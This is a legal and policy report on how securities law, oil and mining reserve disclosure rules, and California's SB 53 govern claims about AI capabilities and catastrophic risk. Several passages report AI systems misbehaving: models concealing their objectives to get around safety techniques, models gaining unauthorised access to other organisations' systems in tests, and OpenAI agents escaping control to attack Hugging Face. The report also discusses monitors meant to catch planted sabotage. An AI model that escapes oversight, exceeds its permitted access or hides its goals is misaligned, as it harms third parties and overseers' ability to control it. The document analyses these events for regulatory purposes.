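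In *2 AI Washing Rulings Apply Familiar Securities Fraud Rules*, Bongiorno, Lewis and colleagues find the same pattern in the decisions of early 2026. Investors' claims go forward only if they identify "concrete, verifiable statements" and plead specific facts that contradicted those statements when they were made. In their view, AI "does not change the law".

A February 2026 ruling on Five9, which sells call-centre software, shows that whether a fraud claim survives can depend on when the statement was made. A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Denies In Part Motion To Dismiss* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed Five9's "leadership in AI" as puffery. The investors also challenged a claim that AI was helping to win large contracts, but their witnesses knew too little about the company as a whole to show that it was false. The part of the case that survived concerned Five9's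 February 2024 forecast that revenue would grow 16% that year. Five9 repeated the forecast in June and cut it to 12.2% in August. The judge found nothing to show that the forecast was false in February, but allowed the claim about June because by then the chief executive had allegedly told staff that sales were well behind.

### Five ways to announce the same model

Under these doctrines, a company's lawyers have a choice of wording. Suppose a listed developer has a model that did well on the fault-repair test. In each row below, the investor would also have to prove the other elements, such as loss.

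| What the developer announces | Legal category | When an investor could sue under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model is transforming software engineering" | Puffery | Almost never |
| "We believe our model is as good as a junior engineer" | Opinion | If the developer didn't believe it, or hid facts that undercut it |
| "We expect to match junior engineers by the end of 2027" | Forecast | If there were no meaningful warnings and the developer knew the forecast was false |
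| "Our model repaired 134 of 200 faults in the laboratory's test" | Fact | If the figure was false and the developer knew this or was reckless |
| Nothing | Silence | Not for silence alone |

The fourth announcement is the most useful to an investor, a customer or a regulator, and the most likely to end in court if something goes wrong. The first contains no useful information and carries almost no legal risk. A developer that cared only about avoiding lawsuits would choose vague praise or say nothing. The reasoning behind the puffery rule is hard to fault in a single case, since nobody can prove that a model isn't transforming software engineering. But when courts apply it to every case, it gives companies a reason to avoid operational definitions.

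This incentive is weaker than it appears. A true statement is not fraud however precise it is, as GitLab's 14 features illustrate, and an honest mistake lacks the necessary intent. The developer most at risk under the fourth row is one that has not checked its number, and discouraging it from publishing is arguably a benefit. Companies also have commercial reasons to be specific, because customers ask for scores and, if the study Polek cites is right, investors pay for substance. King and colleagues add that puffery is a weak defence once a company mixes superlatives with specific figures.

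But even a developer with a sound test faces some risk. It may have to pay lawyers to show that its claim was true, and a judge who does not understand the test may let the case continue, as happened with Level 4. Developers are most tempted to be vague where the evidence is uncertain, such as when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because failure on a test never quite proves that the capability is missing.

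*AI-related securities litigation* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, identified 87 class actions with AI-related allegations filed between 2021 and March 2026. Sixty-seven concerned demand for AI products or the revenue expected from them, and 37 alleged "AI washing", the exaggeration of a company's AI capabilities; some suits did both. Sales figures are easier to contradict than descriptions of technology. The totals depend on what counts as AI-related, which has no standard definition. For 2024, CRA counts 23 suits, while Pao and colleagues count 15.

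### What the government has charged

The SEC and the Justice Department can bring cases without an investor's complaint, and the SEC does not have to show that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. Their first AI cases were simple. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for penalties of $225,000 and $175,000. Delphia had told clients that it used their data to make its AI better at picking investments, but it had not built that ability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC relied on rules for investment advisers, which do not require proof of intent in every case. Schroeder (2026) advises executives to make "validated AI statements instead of marketing copy" when they speak to investors.

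Nate was a private start-up whose shopping app was supposed to complete purchases automatically. In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors the app worked without human intervention except in unusual cases. According to the prosecutors, its true automation rate was effectively zero because workers in the Philippines were making the purchases by hand. The securities and wire fraud charges each carry a maximum of 20 years in prison.

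The iLearningEngines case involved the largest financial collapse. The company lost 99% of its peak market value of $2.4 billion and filed for bankruptcy in December 2024. Prosecutors indicted its chief executive and finance chief in April 2026 for allegedly defrauding investors and banks, according to CRA.

The question in the cases against Delphia and Nate was whether the advertised technology existed or did the work at all, which an investigator could answer by looking at the software or visiting the call centre. Neither case required anyone to decide how capable a working system was. That is the difficult question for developers like OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models undoubtedly exist. The Level 4 claim against General Motors is closer to a test of capability, but the judge put that question off.

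### Investors and everyone else

Rule 10b-5 protects people who buy and sell securities. If a developer falsely announced that its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, and a stranger died in an attack, the stranger's family would have no claim under the rule. Shareholders might have one if the share price fell once the truth came out. California has passed a law that prohibits certain false statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not shareholders lose money.

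A false safety claim may also leave the share price unchanged. Suppose a listed developer conceals that its models have begun to speed up its own research dramatically. When this comes out, some investors might sell because they expect regulation, and others might buy because they expect better products. If the two effects cancel out, shareholders have no loss to sue over, even though the public has been badly misled about something important. The rule can also apply to understatement. In *Basic v. Levinson*, a company denied that it was in merger talks, and the people who sued had sold their shares too cheaply. In principle, investors who sold because a developer played down what its models could do might also sue.

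The rule covers any sale of securities, so it applies to private firms too. But their shares do not trade on an efficient market, so investors cannot use the presumption that the price reflected a false statement. Each investor must instead prove that they relied on the statement, which makes class actions impractical. Private firms also do not publish regular financial reports in which an outsider might notice a discrepancy.

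State law fills part of this gap. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes a decision in which the head of Delaware's business court declined to treat all exaggerated AI claims as puffery. A company may be liable for fraud if it seeks investment by presenting its AI as a working product when it isn't one. The investors in a large private developer are usually well-advised funds that can also negotiate written assurances about its technology. The public never sees those assurances, just as it never saw the milestone in Amazon's agreement with OpenAI.

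OpenAI was still a private company in early December 2026. According to Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, it had filed a confidential draft for a share offering by June. In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the company was meanwhile trying to raise up to $20 billion privately, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A confidential draft becomes public only shortly before a company starts marketing its shares, so outsiders cannot yet compare what OpenAI tells the SEC about AGI with what it tells journalists. Brockman's remark about the AGI era would be very difficult to sue over, because it is an opinion about a feeling and relies on an undefined term.

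### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic has gone through the process that OpenAI postponed. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed a registration statement, which the SEC requires before a company can sell shares to the public. Its main part is the prospectus that investors read. On 18 November the SEC declared the statement effective, and Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, with trading due to start the next day. The offering totalled about $81 billion, of which about $79 billion was for Anthropic and the rest for existing shareholders.

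Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers registration statements, is stricter than Rule 10b-5. It makes the company liable for any material falsehood in the statement, even an honest mistake, and for omitting a material fact that SEC rules required it to include. Investors who can trace their shares to the offering need not prove intent and usually need not prove reliance. The company can reduce what it owes by showing that something else caused the shares to fall. Courts treat puffery and sincere opinions as usual, but the statutory safe harbor for forecasts is unavailable. CRA found Section 11 claims in 22 of the 87 AI-related suits it examined, about a quarter, which is a higher share than in securities class actions generally.

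Anthropic responded with warnings. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. By the count in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the risk factors ran to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in the filing that Facebook's parent company, Meta, made for its own offering. Several of them concern capabilities:

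- AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", now that models contribute to Anthropic's own research.
- Capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.
- Anthropic's models write "a large and growing share of our code", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.
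- Its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline", because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

None of these sentences contains a number, a test or a date, and none mentions AGI. Claims that something "could" or "may" happen are almost impossible to falsify. Anthropic was more definite about the past: it disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An investor could check that statement against the records of the tests.

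Mills called the filing unusually candid. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the filing played down the danger "quite a lot". Mowshowitz also drew attention to a less prominent point, that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Both readings are defensible, because Anthropic named extreme dangers that no company had named to investors before but gave investors little to measure them by.

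Long lists of warnings also have a legal use. King and colleagues explain that a company that has already disclosed a risk can argue that later bad news gave the market no new information and so did not cause investors' losses. Companies face no comparable penalty for warning too much. The law therefore gives developers good reason to mention every conceivable danger but little reason to estimate how likely any of them is.

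However, a warning can itself mislead if it describes as a possibility something that has already happened. In one of the suits CRA examined, investors in the software company ON24 alleged that the risks in its offering documents "had already manifested". Anthropic came close to this problem in November, when it determined that it had met its threshold for automated AI research while its prospectus still described this as a possibility. Without a change, Anthropic would have presented a known fact as a possibility in a document for which it would be liable without proof of intent. It amended the prospectus eight days before the SEC declared the filing effective.

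### Whether required disclosures remove the choice

One answer to the problem of vagueness is that public companies cannot simply choose what to disclose. SEC rules require them to describe their business, the main risks to it, and any known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their finances. Anthropic's amendment is the best evidence for this view. The company's safety policy allowed it to keep most of the reasoning behind the threshold private, but around the offering it had to tell every potential investor, in one sentence, where it stood.

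Investors learned little from that sentence. The rules required Anthropic to disclose a material development, but Anthropic had written the threshold and judged whether it had been met. An investor who thought the announcement premature, or much too late, could hardly prove it false without showing that Anthropic had not made the determination. A competitor with no such policy would have had no threshold to report on. If companies must disclose where they stand on thresholds but may write the thresholds themselves, they can most easily avoid an awkward disclosure by having a vague threshold or none.

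The obligation is also strictest at the offering. The SEC may act against a company that later leaves a required trend out of an annual report, but after *Macquarie* its shareholders cannot sue under Rule 10b-5 unless the omission makes another statement in the report misleading. The safe harbor also becomes available for the company's later forecasts, although the Act does not define when a statement stops being "in connection with" the offering.

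The required items are also about money. A developer has to discuss a capability if it is likely to change revenue, costs or legal exposure, and the developer initially makes that judgement itself. It does not have to report a score from a particular test, under a particular setup, on a particular date. The SEC could require such reporting, since it already prescribes in detail what an oil company may call a proved reserve.

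## How oil and mineral reserves are defined and reported

An oil company that sells shares to the US public must report how much oil and gas it can expect to recover from the ground, as of the last day of each financial year. Engineers infer this quantity from wells and surveys because nobody can see it directly. The company has a reason to exaggerate, because investors value it partly by what it has left to sell. This estimate is probably the closest thing to a capability threshold among the disclosures US securities law requires. The SEC adopted its first rules on these estimates in 1978. Since then, one of the world's largest companies has broken the rules and the SEC has rewritten them.

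### Reasonable certainty

The main category is "proved reserves". eCFR's *Financial accounting and reporting for oil and gas producing activities*, a federal regulation, defines these as quantities that a company can estimate "with reasonable certainty to be economically producible" from known reservoirs under existing economic conditions, operating methods and regulations. Oil that the company could produce only after its licence expires does not count unless renewal is reasonably certain.

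For companies that estimate reserves with probabilities, the SEC defines "reasonable certainty" as at least a 90% chance of recovering the stated quantity or more. Companies that use a single value for each input need "a high degree of confidence", meaning that later data should be much more likely to raise the estimate or leave it unchanged than to lower it. Outsiders can check this over time, since a company that keeps revising its estimates downwards was probably never reasonably certain of them.

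Less certain oil counts as either "probable" or "possible" reserves. A company must have at least a 50% chance of recovering its proved and probable reserves together, and at least a 10% chance of recovering all three categories together. Suppose the amount a company might recover from a field follows a bell curve with an average of 100 million barrels and a standard deviation of 20 million. The company has a 90% chance of recovering at least 74 million barrels, a 50% chance of at least 100 million, and a 10% chance of at least 126 million. It could therefore report 74 million barrels as proved and 26 million each as probable and possible.

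eCFR's *Disclosure by Registrants Engaged in Oil and Gas Producing Activities* requires companies to report proved reserves but makes reporting probable and possible reserves optional. Companies must also add up the proved reserves of their fields by simple arithmetic, which makes the total very cautious. Ten independent fields like the one above would have 744 million barrels of proved reserves, but there would be a 90% chance of recovering at least 919 million, because low recovery from some fields would probably be offset by higher recovery from others.

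A company can count oil from undrilled locations as reserves only if it has adopted a plan to drill there within five years, unless specific circumstances justify a longer wait. It must report its progress each year. Deloitte's *Energy, Resources, and Industrials* reproduces a sample comment in which SEC staff compare the reserves a company developed during the year with the amount still undeveloped. A company that had 500 million undeveloped barrels and developed 50 million a year would need ten years to develop them all, so it would have to explain how its plan fits the five-year limit.

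According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil and gas disclosure rules*, accounting standards also require companies to provide a table of the specific causes of any change in reserves from the previous year, such as purchases, improved recovery methods and revisions of earlier estimates. Suppose proved reserves rise from 1,000 million barrels to 1,050 million. If the table shows a purchase of 150 million and a downward revision of 100 million, readers can tell that the increase came from the purchase and that last year's estimate was too high.

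### Shell's 4.47 billion barrels

Between January and May 2004, Shell announced that 4.47 billion barrels (counting gas as an equivalent amount of oil) of its proved reserves at the end of 2002, about 23% of the total, did not meet the SEC's definition. The oil and gas still existed, but Shell had put it in the wrong category. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2004), which Shell accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes how this happened.

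Investors compare oil companies by their reserves replacement ratio, the proved reserves a company adds divided by what it produces. Shell's ratio had lagged behind its competitors' for several years, and in 1997 it set up a team to examine, among other things, whether its estimates were too conservative. The next year it told staff to raise proved reserves in mature fields to the "expectation" level, roughly the amount it had an even chance of recovering. In the example above, this change would raise proved reserves from 74 million barrels to 100 million without anyone finding more oil. It accounted for nearly 40% of the proved reserves Shell added in 1998, and for more than 1.2 billion barrels by 2001. Shell's only public explanation was "Estimation methods have been refined during 1998."

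Shell's internal guidelines also departed from the SEC's rule by not requiring a market for the oil or gas, or a commitment to develop the field. In 1997 Shell counted the equivalent of more than 550 million barrels in Gorgon, an Australian gas field, although it had no sales contract, no firm development plan and no final decision to invest. Its partners in the field counted none. By December 2002 Shell's own staff recognised Gorgon as a "dodgy" booking, but the guidelines called for caution about removing reserves, and Gorgon stayed in the total until 2004.

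Shell's internal verifier was a retired Shell engineer who worked part-time, had no staff, and reported to the managers whose figures he audited. He visited each operation at most once every four years. He warned about the Nigerian reserves in three successive annual reports but could not make anyone change the figures. From January 1999 until September 2003, he did not rate any operation "unsatisfactory".

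In September 2003 an internal review found that Shell's business plans did not support about 750 million barrels of its proved reserves in Nigeria. By November the reviewers had found another 800 million barrels that were not ready to be counted as proved. Shell then examined its reserves worldwide and made its first announcement on 9 January 2004, before any outside agency was involved. The revision lowered its reserves replacement ratio for 1998 to 2002 from 100% to about 80%, and for 1999 alone from 56% to −5%.

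On the day of the announcement, shares in Shell's British parent company fell 7.5%, cutting its market value by about £2.9 billion, according to Mondo Visione's *UK’s Financial Services Authority Fines Shell £17,000,000 For Market Abuse* (2004). The chairman and the head of exploration resigned in March at the boards' request. In August Shell agreed to pay a $120 million penalty in the United States, and Britain's Financial Services Authority fined it £17 million. In 2010 the SEC began distributing about $113.5 million from the US settlement to more than 84,000 investors, according to NYU Law.

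Individual responsibility was harder to establish. Lawyers for Sir Philip Watts, the former chairman, disputed the British findings in *Letter from Sir Philip Watts to the FSA*, published by Mondaq. They argued that none of the internal warnings had stated that the reserves were false or that Shell should remove them. The British regulator ended its enquiries into individuals the following year without taking action, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Closes Enquiries Into Shell Individuals* (2005).

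The SEC found that Shell had violated Rule 10b-5. It could compare Shell's guidelines point by point with a published definition of "proved", so it did not have to argue about what a reasonable investor would understand by the word. The definition did not prevent the overstatement, which lasted at least six years. Outsiders saw mainly totals, and only Shell's internal records showed that those totals broke the rule.

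### The price on the last day of the year

Whether oil is "economically producible" depends on its price. Under the original rules, companies used the price on the last day of their financial year. This rule was precise, and a company could not choose a more flattering price, but a brief price change could sharply alter its reserves. Suppose a field costs $60 a barrel to operate, and oil sells for $80 until it drops to $50 in the last week of December. The field would have no proved reserves on 31 December, even though nothing had changed underground, and would regain them all if the price recovered in January.

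Companies responded by publishing figures of their own. In its *2004 Financial and Operating Review*, ExxonMobil reported that it had replaced 125% of its production, "excluding asset sales and year-end price/cost revisions". That figure may have represented its business more fairly, but investors could not compare it directly with a competitor's official figure.

The SEC changed the rule in December 2008 and explained why in *Modernization of Oil and Gas Reporting* (2009). Companies now use the average of the prices on the first day of each of the previous twelve months. In the example, that average is $80, so the field keeps its reserves. Some companies and accountants had asked for futures prices, which managers use for planning. The SEC refused because futures prices are not available everywhere, so each company would have had to fill the gaps with its own assumptions. It intended the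 figures to let investors compare quantities of oil, not to show what the oil was worth.

The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, objected that averages hide price volatility, which is part of the industry's economics. Averaging does lose this information. On 31 December, the company in the example would report reserves that cost $10 a barrel more to produce than they would sell for that day. The SEC partly made up for this by letting companies add a table showing their reserves at other prices.

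The reform also replaced a list of specified field tests with a broader category, "reliable technology", meaning methods that have given consistent and repeatable results in the field. Companies can now use new methods without waiting for the SEC to approve them, but outsiders no longer have a fixed list to check them against. In return, companies must describe in general terms the technologies behind material additions to their reserves. SEC staff had already conceded, in guidance on the older definitions, that it was "difficult, if not impossible" to write definitions that easily covered every situation.

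### The expert who signs

The rules for mining rely more on individual experts. The SEC replaced its old mining guide with subpart 1300 of Regulation S-K (SEC, 2018), which companies had to follow for financial years beginning in 2021 or later. A company's estimates must now come from a "qualified person". According to Deloitte's *Disclosure by Registrants Engaged in Mining Operations*, this person needs at least five years' relevant experience with the type of deposit and the type of work, and must belong to a recognised professional body that can suspend or expel them.

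The qualified person signs and dates a technical report summary, which the company files publicly when it first reports reserves at an important site and whenever they change materially. eCFR's *Qualified person, technical report summary, and technical studies* states that the signer cannot disclaim responsibility for work by outside specialists that the summary relies on. In mining, the qualified person uses professional judgement to choose a price and must explain the choice, whereas an oil company gets its price from a formula.

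The signer can be an employee of the mining company if the company discloses this. An outside firm can sign without naming the person who did the work. The arrangement mainly ensures that someone with relevant expertise vouches for the number and, if named, risks their professional reputation.

SEC staff enforce the requirement. A review by Missouri University of Science and Technology (2025) quotes a letter in which the staff told District Metals Corp. to make clear that its exploration results rested on a qualified person's work. They also told the company that they did not accept the Canadian mining code's definitions in place of their own, so a figure that satisfies one code may not satisfy the other.

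### A reserves report for AI

The table below is a hypothetical adaptation of these SEC rules to AI, not a proposal by a regulator or a developer.

| Device | Oil or mining rule | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence grades | Proved, probable and possible reserves | Levels of performance that the model has a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of reaching or exceeding |
| Fixed date | Last day of the financial year | A set day each quarter, covering internal models as well as released ones |
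| Prescribed conditions | Twelve-month average price, with other prices optional | A standard test setup, with the developer's preferred setup reported beside it |
| Signing expert | Qualified person | A named evaluator who answers to a professional body |
| Reconciliation | Causes of the change since last year | Separate figures for changes in the model, the test setup and the tasks |

If the limited number of faults were the only source of uncertainty, the model that repaired 134 of 200 software faults would have about a 90% chance of a true repair rate of at least 63%, a 50% chance of at least 67%, and a 10% chance of at least 71%. A developer advertising the model to customers should use the 63% figure, for the same reason that an oil company reports proved reserves.

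For a dangerous capability, the cautious figure is the higher one. If the task were writing cyberattacks, a developer that reported only the "proved" 63% would be understating what the model might do, and regulators would need the 71%. Oil companies can leave out possible reserves because the rules mainly guard against exaggeration, but a safety report would have to include the "possible" figure. METR made a similar complaint about the answer options in Anthropic's staff survey.

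Reconciliation may be the most useful practice to copy, because developers often change the test setup and the model at the same time. Suppose last year's model repaired 90 faults and this year's repairs 134. The evaluator reruns last year's model on the same faults with this year's software and computing budget, and it repairs 110. Of the 44 additional repairs, 20 came from the new setup and 24 from the new model. A reconciliation would have listed OpenAI's entire July jump on ARC-AGI-3 under the setup and the choice of games, because OpenAI changed two settings and kept the same model.

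The date and the signature would be harder for AI developers to copy. An annual report as of 31 December 2025 would have described GPT-5.2, and by the following November OpenAI had released at least five newer models. Even a quarterly report might miss a model. AI evaluation has no established professional body that can expel careless members, so at first an evaluator's signature would carry less weight than a mining engineer's.

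### Where the comparison fails

Shell could change how it interpreted the definition of proved reserves, but it could not change the oil field being measured. An AI developer, however, can train a model to score well on a particular test. The SEC can therefore publish its method and keep it for decades, while an AI evaluator has to keep the test tasks secret and replace them. New tasks make it harder to compare this year's score with last year's, unless the developer keeps the old model available to run on them.

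Drilling also eventually shows whether an estimate of reserves was right. In Oman, where Shell owned about a third of the national oil company, production began falling steeply in 2001. Shell kept reporting the reserves based on an "aspirational" forecast, but the falling output made the figure steadily harder to defend, and Shell later removed 393 million barrels. Customers can test a claim that a model has a capability in much the same way, by using the model. A claim that a model lacks a capability has no equivalent test, because failed attempts never prove it and the first success may be an attack.

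Gorgon is a closer parallel to a rule-out, because nothing happened at the field that forced Shell to reconsider its claim. Shell's guidelines also did not require staff to remove reserves that no longer qualified. The SEC addresses this problem for undrilled oil with the five-year limit. A rule-out could also expire, perhaps after six months, unless the evaluator repeated the tests with the latest tools. The developer would also have to withdraw the finding as soon as someone got better results from the same model, as another team did with GPT-4 Turbo.

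## California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted on 29 September 2025 and in force since January 2026, each large AI developer writes its own capability thresholds, and the state can penalise it for breaking or misdescribing them. The SEC, by contrast, wrote the definition of proved reserves itself and made every oil company use it.

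### Who must do what

The law covers "frontier developers", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policies (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

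| Duty | Who | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review it at least once a year; publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers | At or before release |
| Summarise in that report the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Large developers | At or before release |
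| Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using models internally | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | All frontier developers | Always |
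| Make no such statement about complying with its own framework | Large developers | Always |

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
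- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The law specifies how large the harm must be but not how likely. A 1% chance of a billion-dollar attack might be "material" to one judge and not to another. The second item on the list also excludes attacks in which people supervise the model, such as a billion-dollar cyberattack closely directed by a criminal gang. A developer that lied about how much its model helps human hackers might therefore not have lied about "catastrophic risk", although it could still have lied about complying with its framework.

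### A rule that the company writes for itself

The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and what safeguards it applies as a result. The law does not set the thresholds. A developer that fails to comply with the thresholds it has published violates the law, even if another developer with a weaker framework could lawfully do the same thing.

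OpenAI's framework shows how much freedom this leaves. OpenAI wrote it in April 2025, before the law existed, and aimed it at "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It said its safeguards also address many lesser harms, but it designed its thresholds around a catastrophe far larger than the one in the statute.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company that barely qualifies as large, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The law does not specify how to count violations, so releasing a model without a required safeguard might count as one violation or as a new one each day. Smaller frontier developers must also avoid false statements, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones.

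According to a California legislative analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions to be exempt, so a sincere but careless claim is not protected. The attorney general therefore has an easier task than an investor suing under Rule 10b-5, who has to prove intent or recklessness as well as a financial loss.

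The exemption covers only statements. If a developer misreads its own framework in good faith, the law may excuse it for saying that it complied, but contains no similar excuse for failing to comply.

No outside body has to check any of this. The transparency report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, but a developer can truthfully report that none were. Developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general's best source of information may be the developers' own staff. The law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

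The drafters did care about checkable definitions of whom the law covers. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of terms such as "frontier model" and consider whether people outside a company could verify that it is covered. The law has no equivalent process for the capability thresholds.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

The first public dispute came about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but could not rule this out because the model had passed the marks OpenAI had set on all three of its cyber tests.

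The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its framework required for such a model. These safeguards protect against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

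The disputed words are in a table in OpenAI's framework. For models with High cyber capability, one line in the safeguards column begins "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and applies to "large-scale internal deployment".

According to a neighbouring column, the risk is that a model able to get around OpenAI's monitoring could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

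The Midas Project interprets OpenAI's wording as requiring the safeguards for every High cyber model before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. OpenAI says they are required only for a High cyber model that also has long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it. OpenAI conceded in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to make its "intended meaning" more explicit in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53 and similar laws.

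The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The line about safeguards contains no condition, and the words about autonomy appear only in the explanation of the risk. The framework's entry for long-range autonomy already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with High capabilities, so the cyber line would add little if it too applied only to autonomous models. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments OpenAI might use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to argue that a model lacks autonomy within a safeguards report, rather than use that argument as a reason to skip the report.

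OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards better. If a danger requires two capabilities and a model has only one, safeguards against that danger achieve little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, long before the dispute, gives OpenAI some support because it says only that High cyber capability "probably" triggers the misalignment safeguards. But Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

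Even if OpenAI's reading is right, someone has to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitute tests and on the judgement of its own experts. The evidence in the system card is mixed:

- The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of multi-stage attacks, which supports OpenAI.
- It completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, and OpenAI itself described its results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy".
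- US government testers saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours.
- Apollo Research, which tested the model for sabotage, warned that its gains "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability".

OpenAI therefore ruled out a capability without giving an operational definition of it. OpenAI had no passing score for long-range autonomy, so no result could have contradicted the claim.

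Whether OpenAI had the safeguards was less open to dispute. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not have been adequate for a report on the risks of internal deployment. Whether OpenAI broke the law therefore depends almost entirely on which reading a court would adopt. If the safeguards were required, a court would still have to apply the requirement that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls "super vague".

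OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding one sentence to its framework the day before the release. It would then have had 30 days under the law to publish the new text and its reasons for the change. Instead, it put a note in the system card, and the legal effect of that note is unclear. OpenAI had to publish a revised framework by 7 March if the note changed the framework, but had nothing further to publish if the note only explained what the framework already meant.

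The dispute also shows a drawback of caution. OpenAI treated the model as High to be safe, without having established that it was. The disputed line would not have applied to a developer that waited for proof.

### What the attorney general did next

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has not announced a case over GPT-5.3-Codex, and events in July gave it a bigger possible case to consider.

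That month, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the state's later complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. In August, fifteen states led by Iowa demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show it would run them responsibly (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). California was not among them, but it was conducting its own investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Attorney General's Office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

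California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight", while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

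Like the February dispute, the case concerns safeguards on models that OpenAI was using internally. The Midas Project had complained that protection against a model acting against its developer's wishes was missing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cites the Hugging Face attack as a reason to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. But the attack involved different models, and it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February.

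The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair-competition law covers business practices that break other laws, so the state could still argue that OpenAI violated SB 53. But neither law depends on a capability threshold. To win on nuisance, the state has to show that OpenAI's conduct unreasonably interfered with the public's rights, which a judge can consider without deciding what "High" meant or how autonomous a model was. After an attack, a broad standard may be more useful to a prosecutor than a company's own rule, but it would have been much less useful in February, when nobody had yet been harmed.

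### Safer to promise less

Suppose one developer promises not to use a powerful model internally until its monitoring catches 95% of planted sabotage attempts, but starts using the model when the monitoring catches 93%. Another promises "appropriate safeguards" and has almost no monitoring. California could easily prove that the first developer had broken its framework, even though the second is more dangerous.

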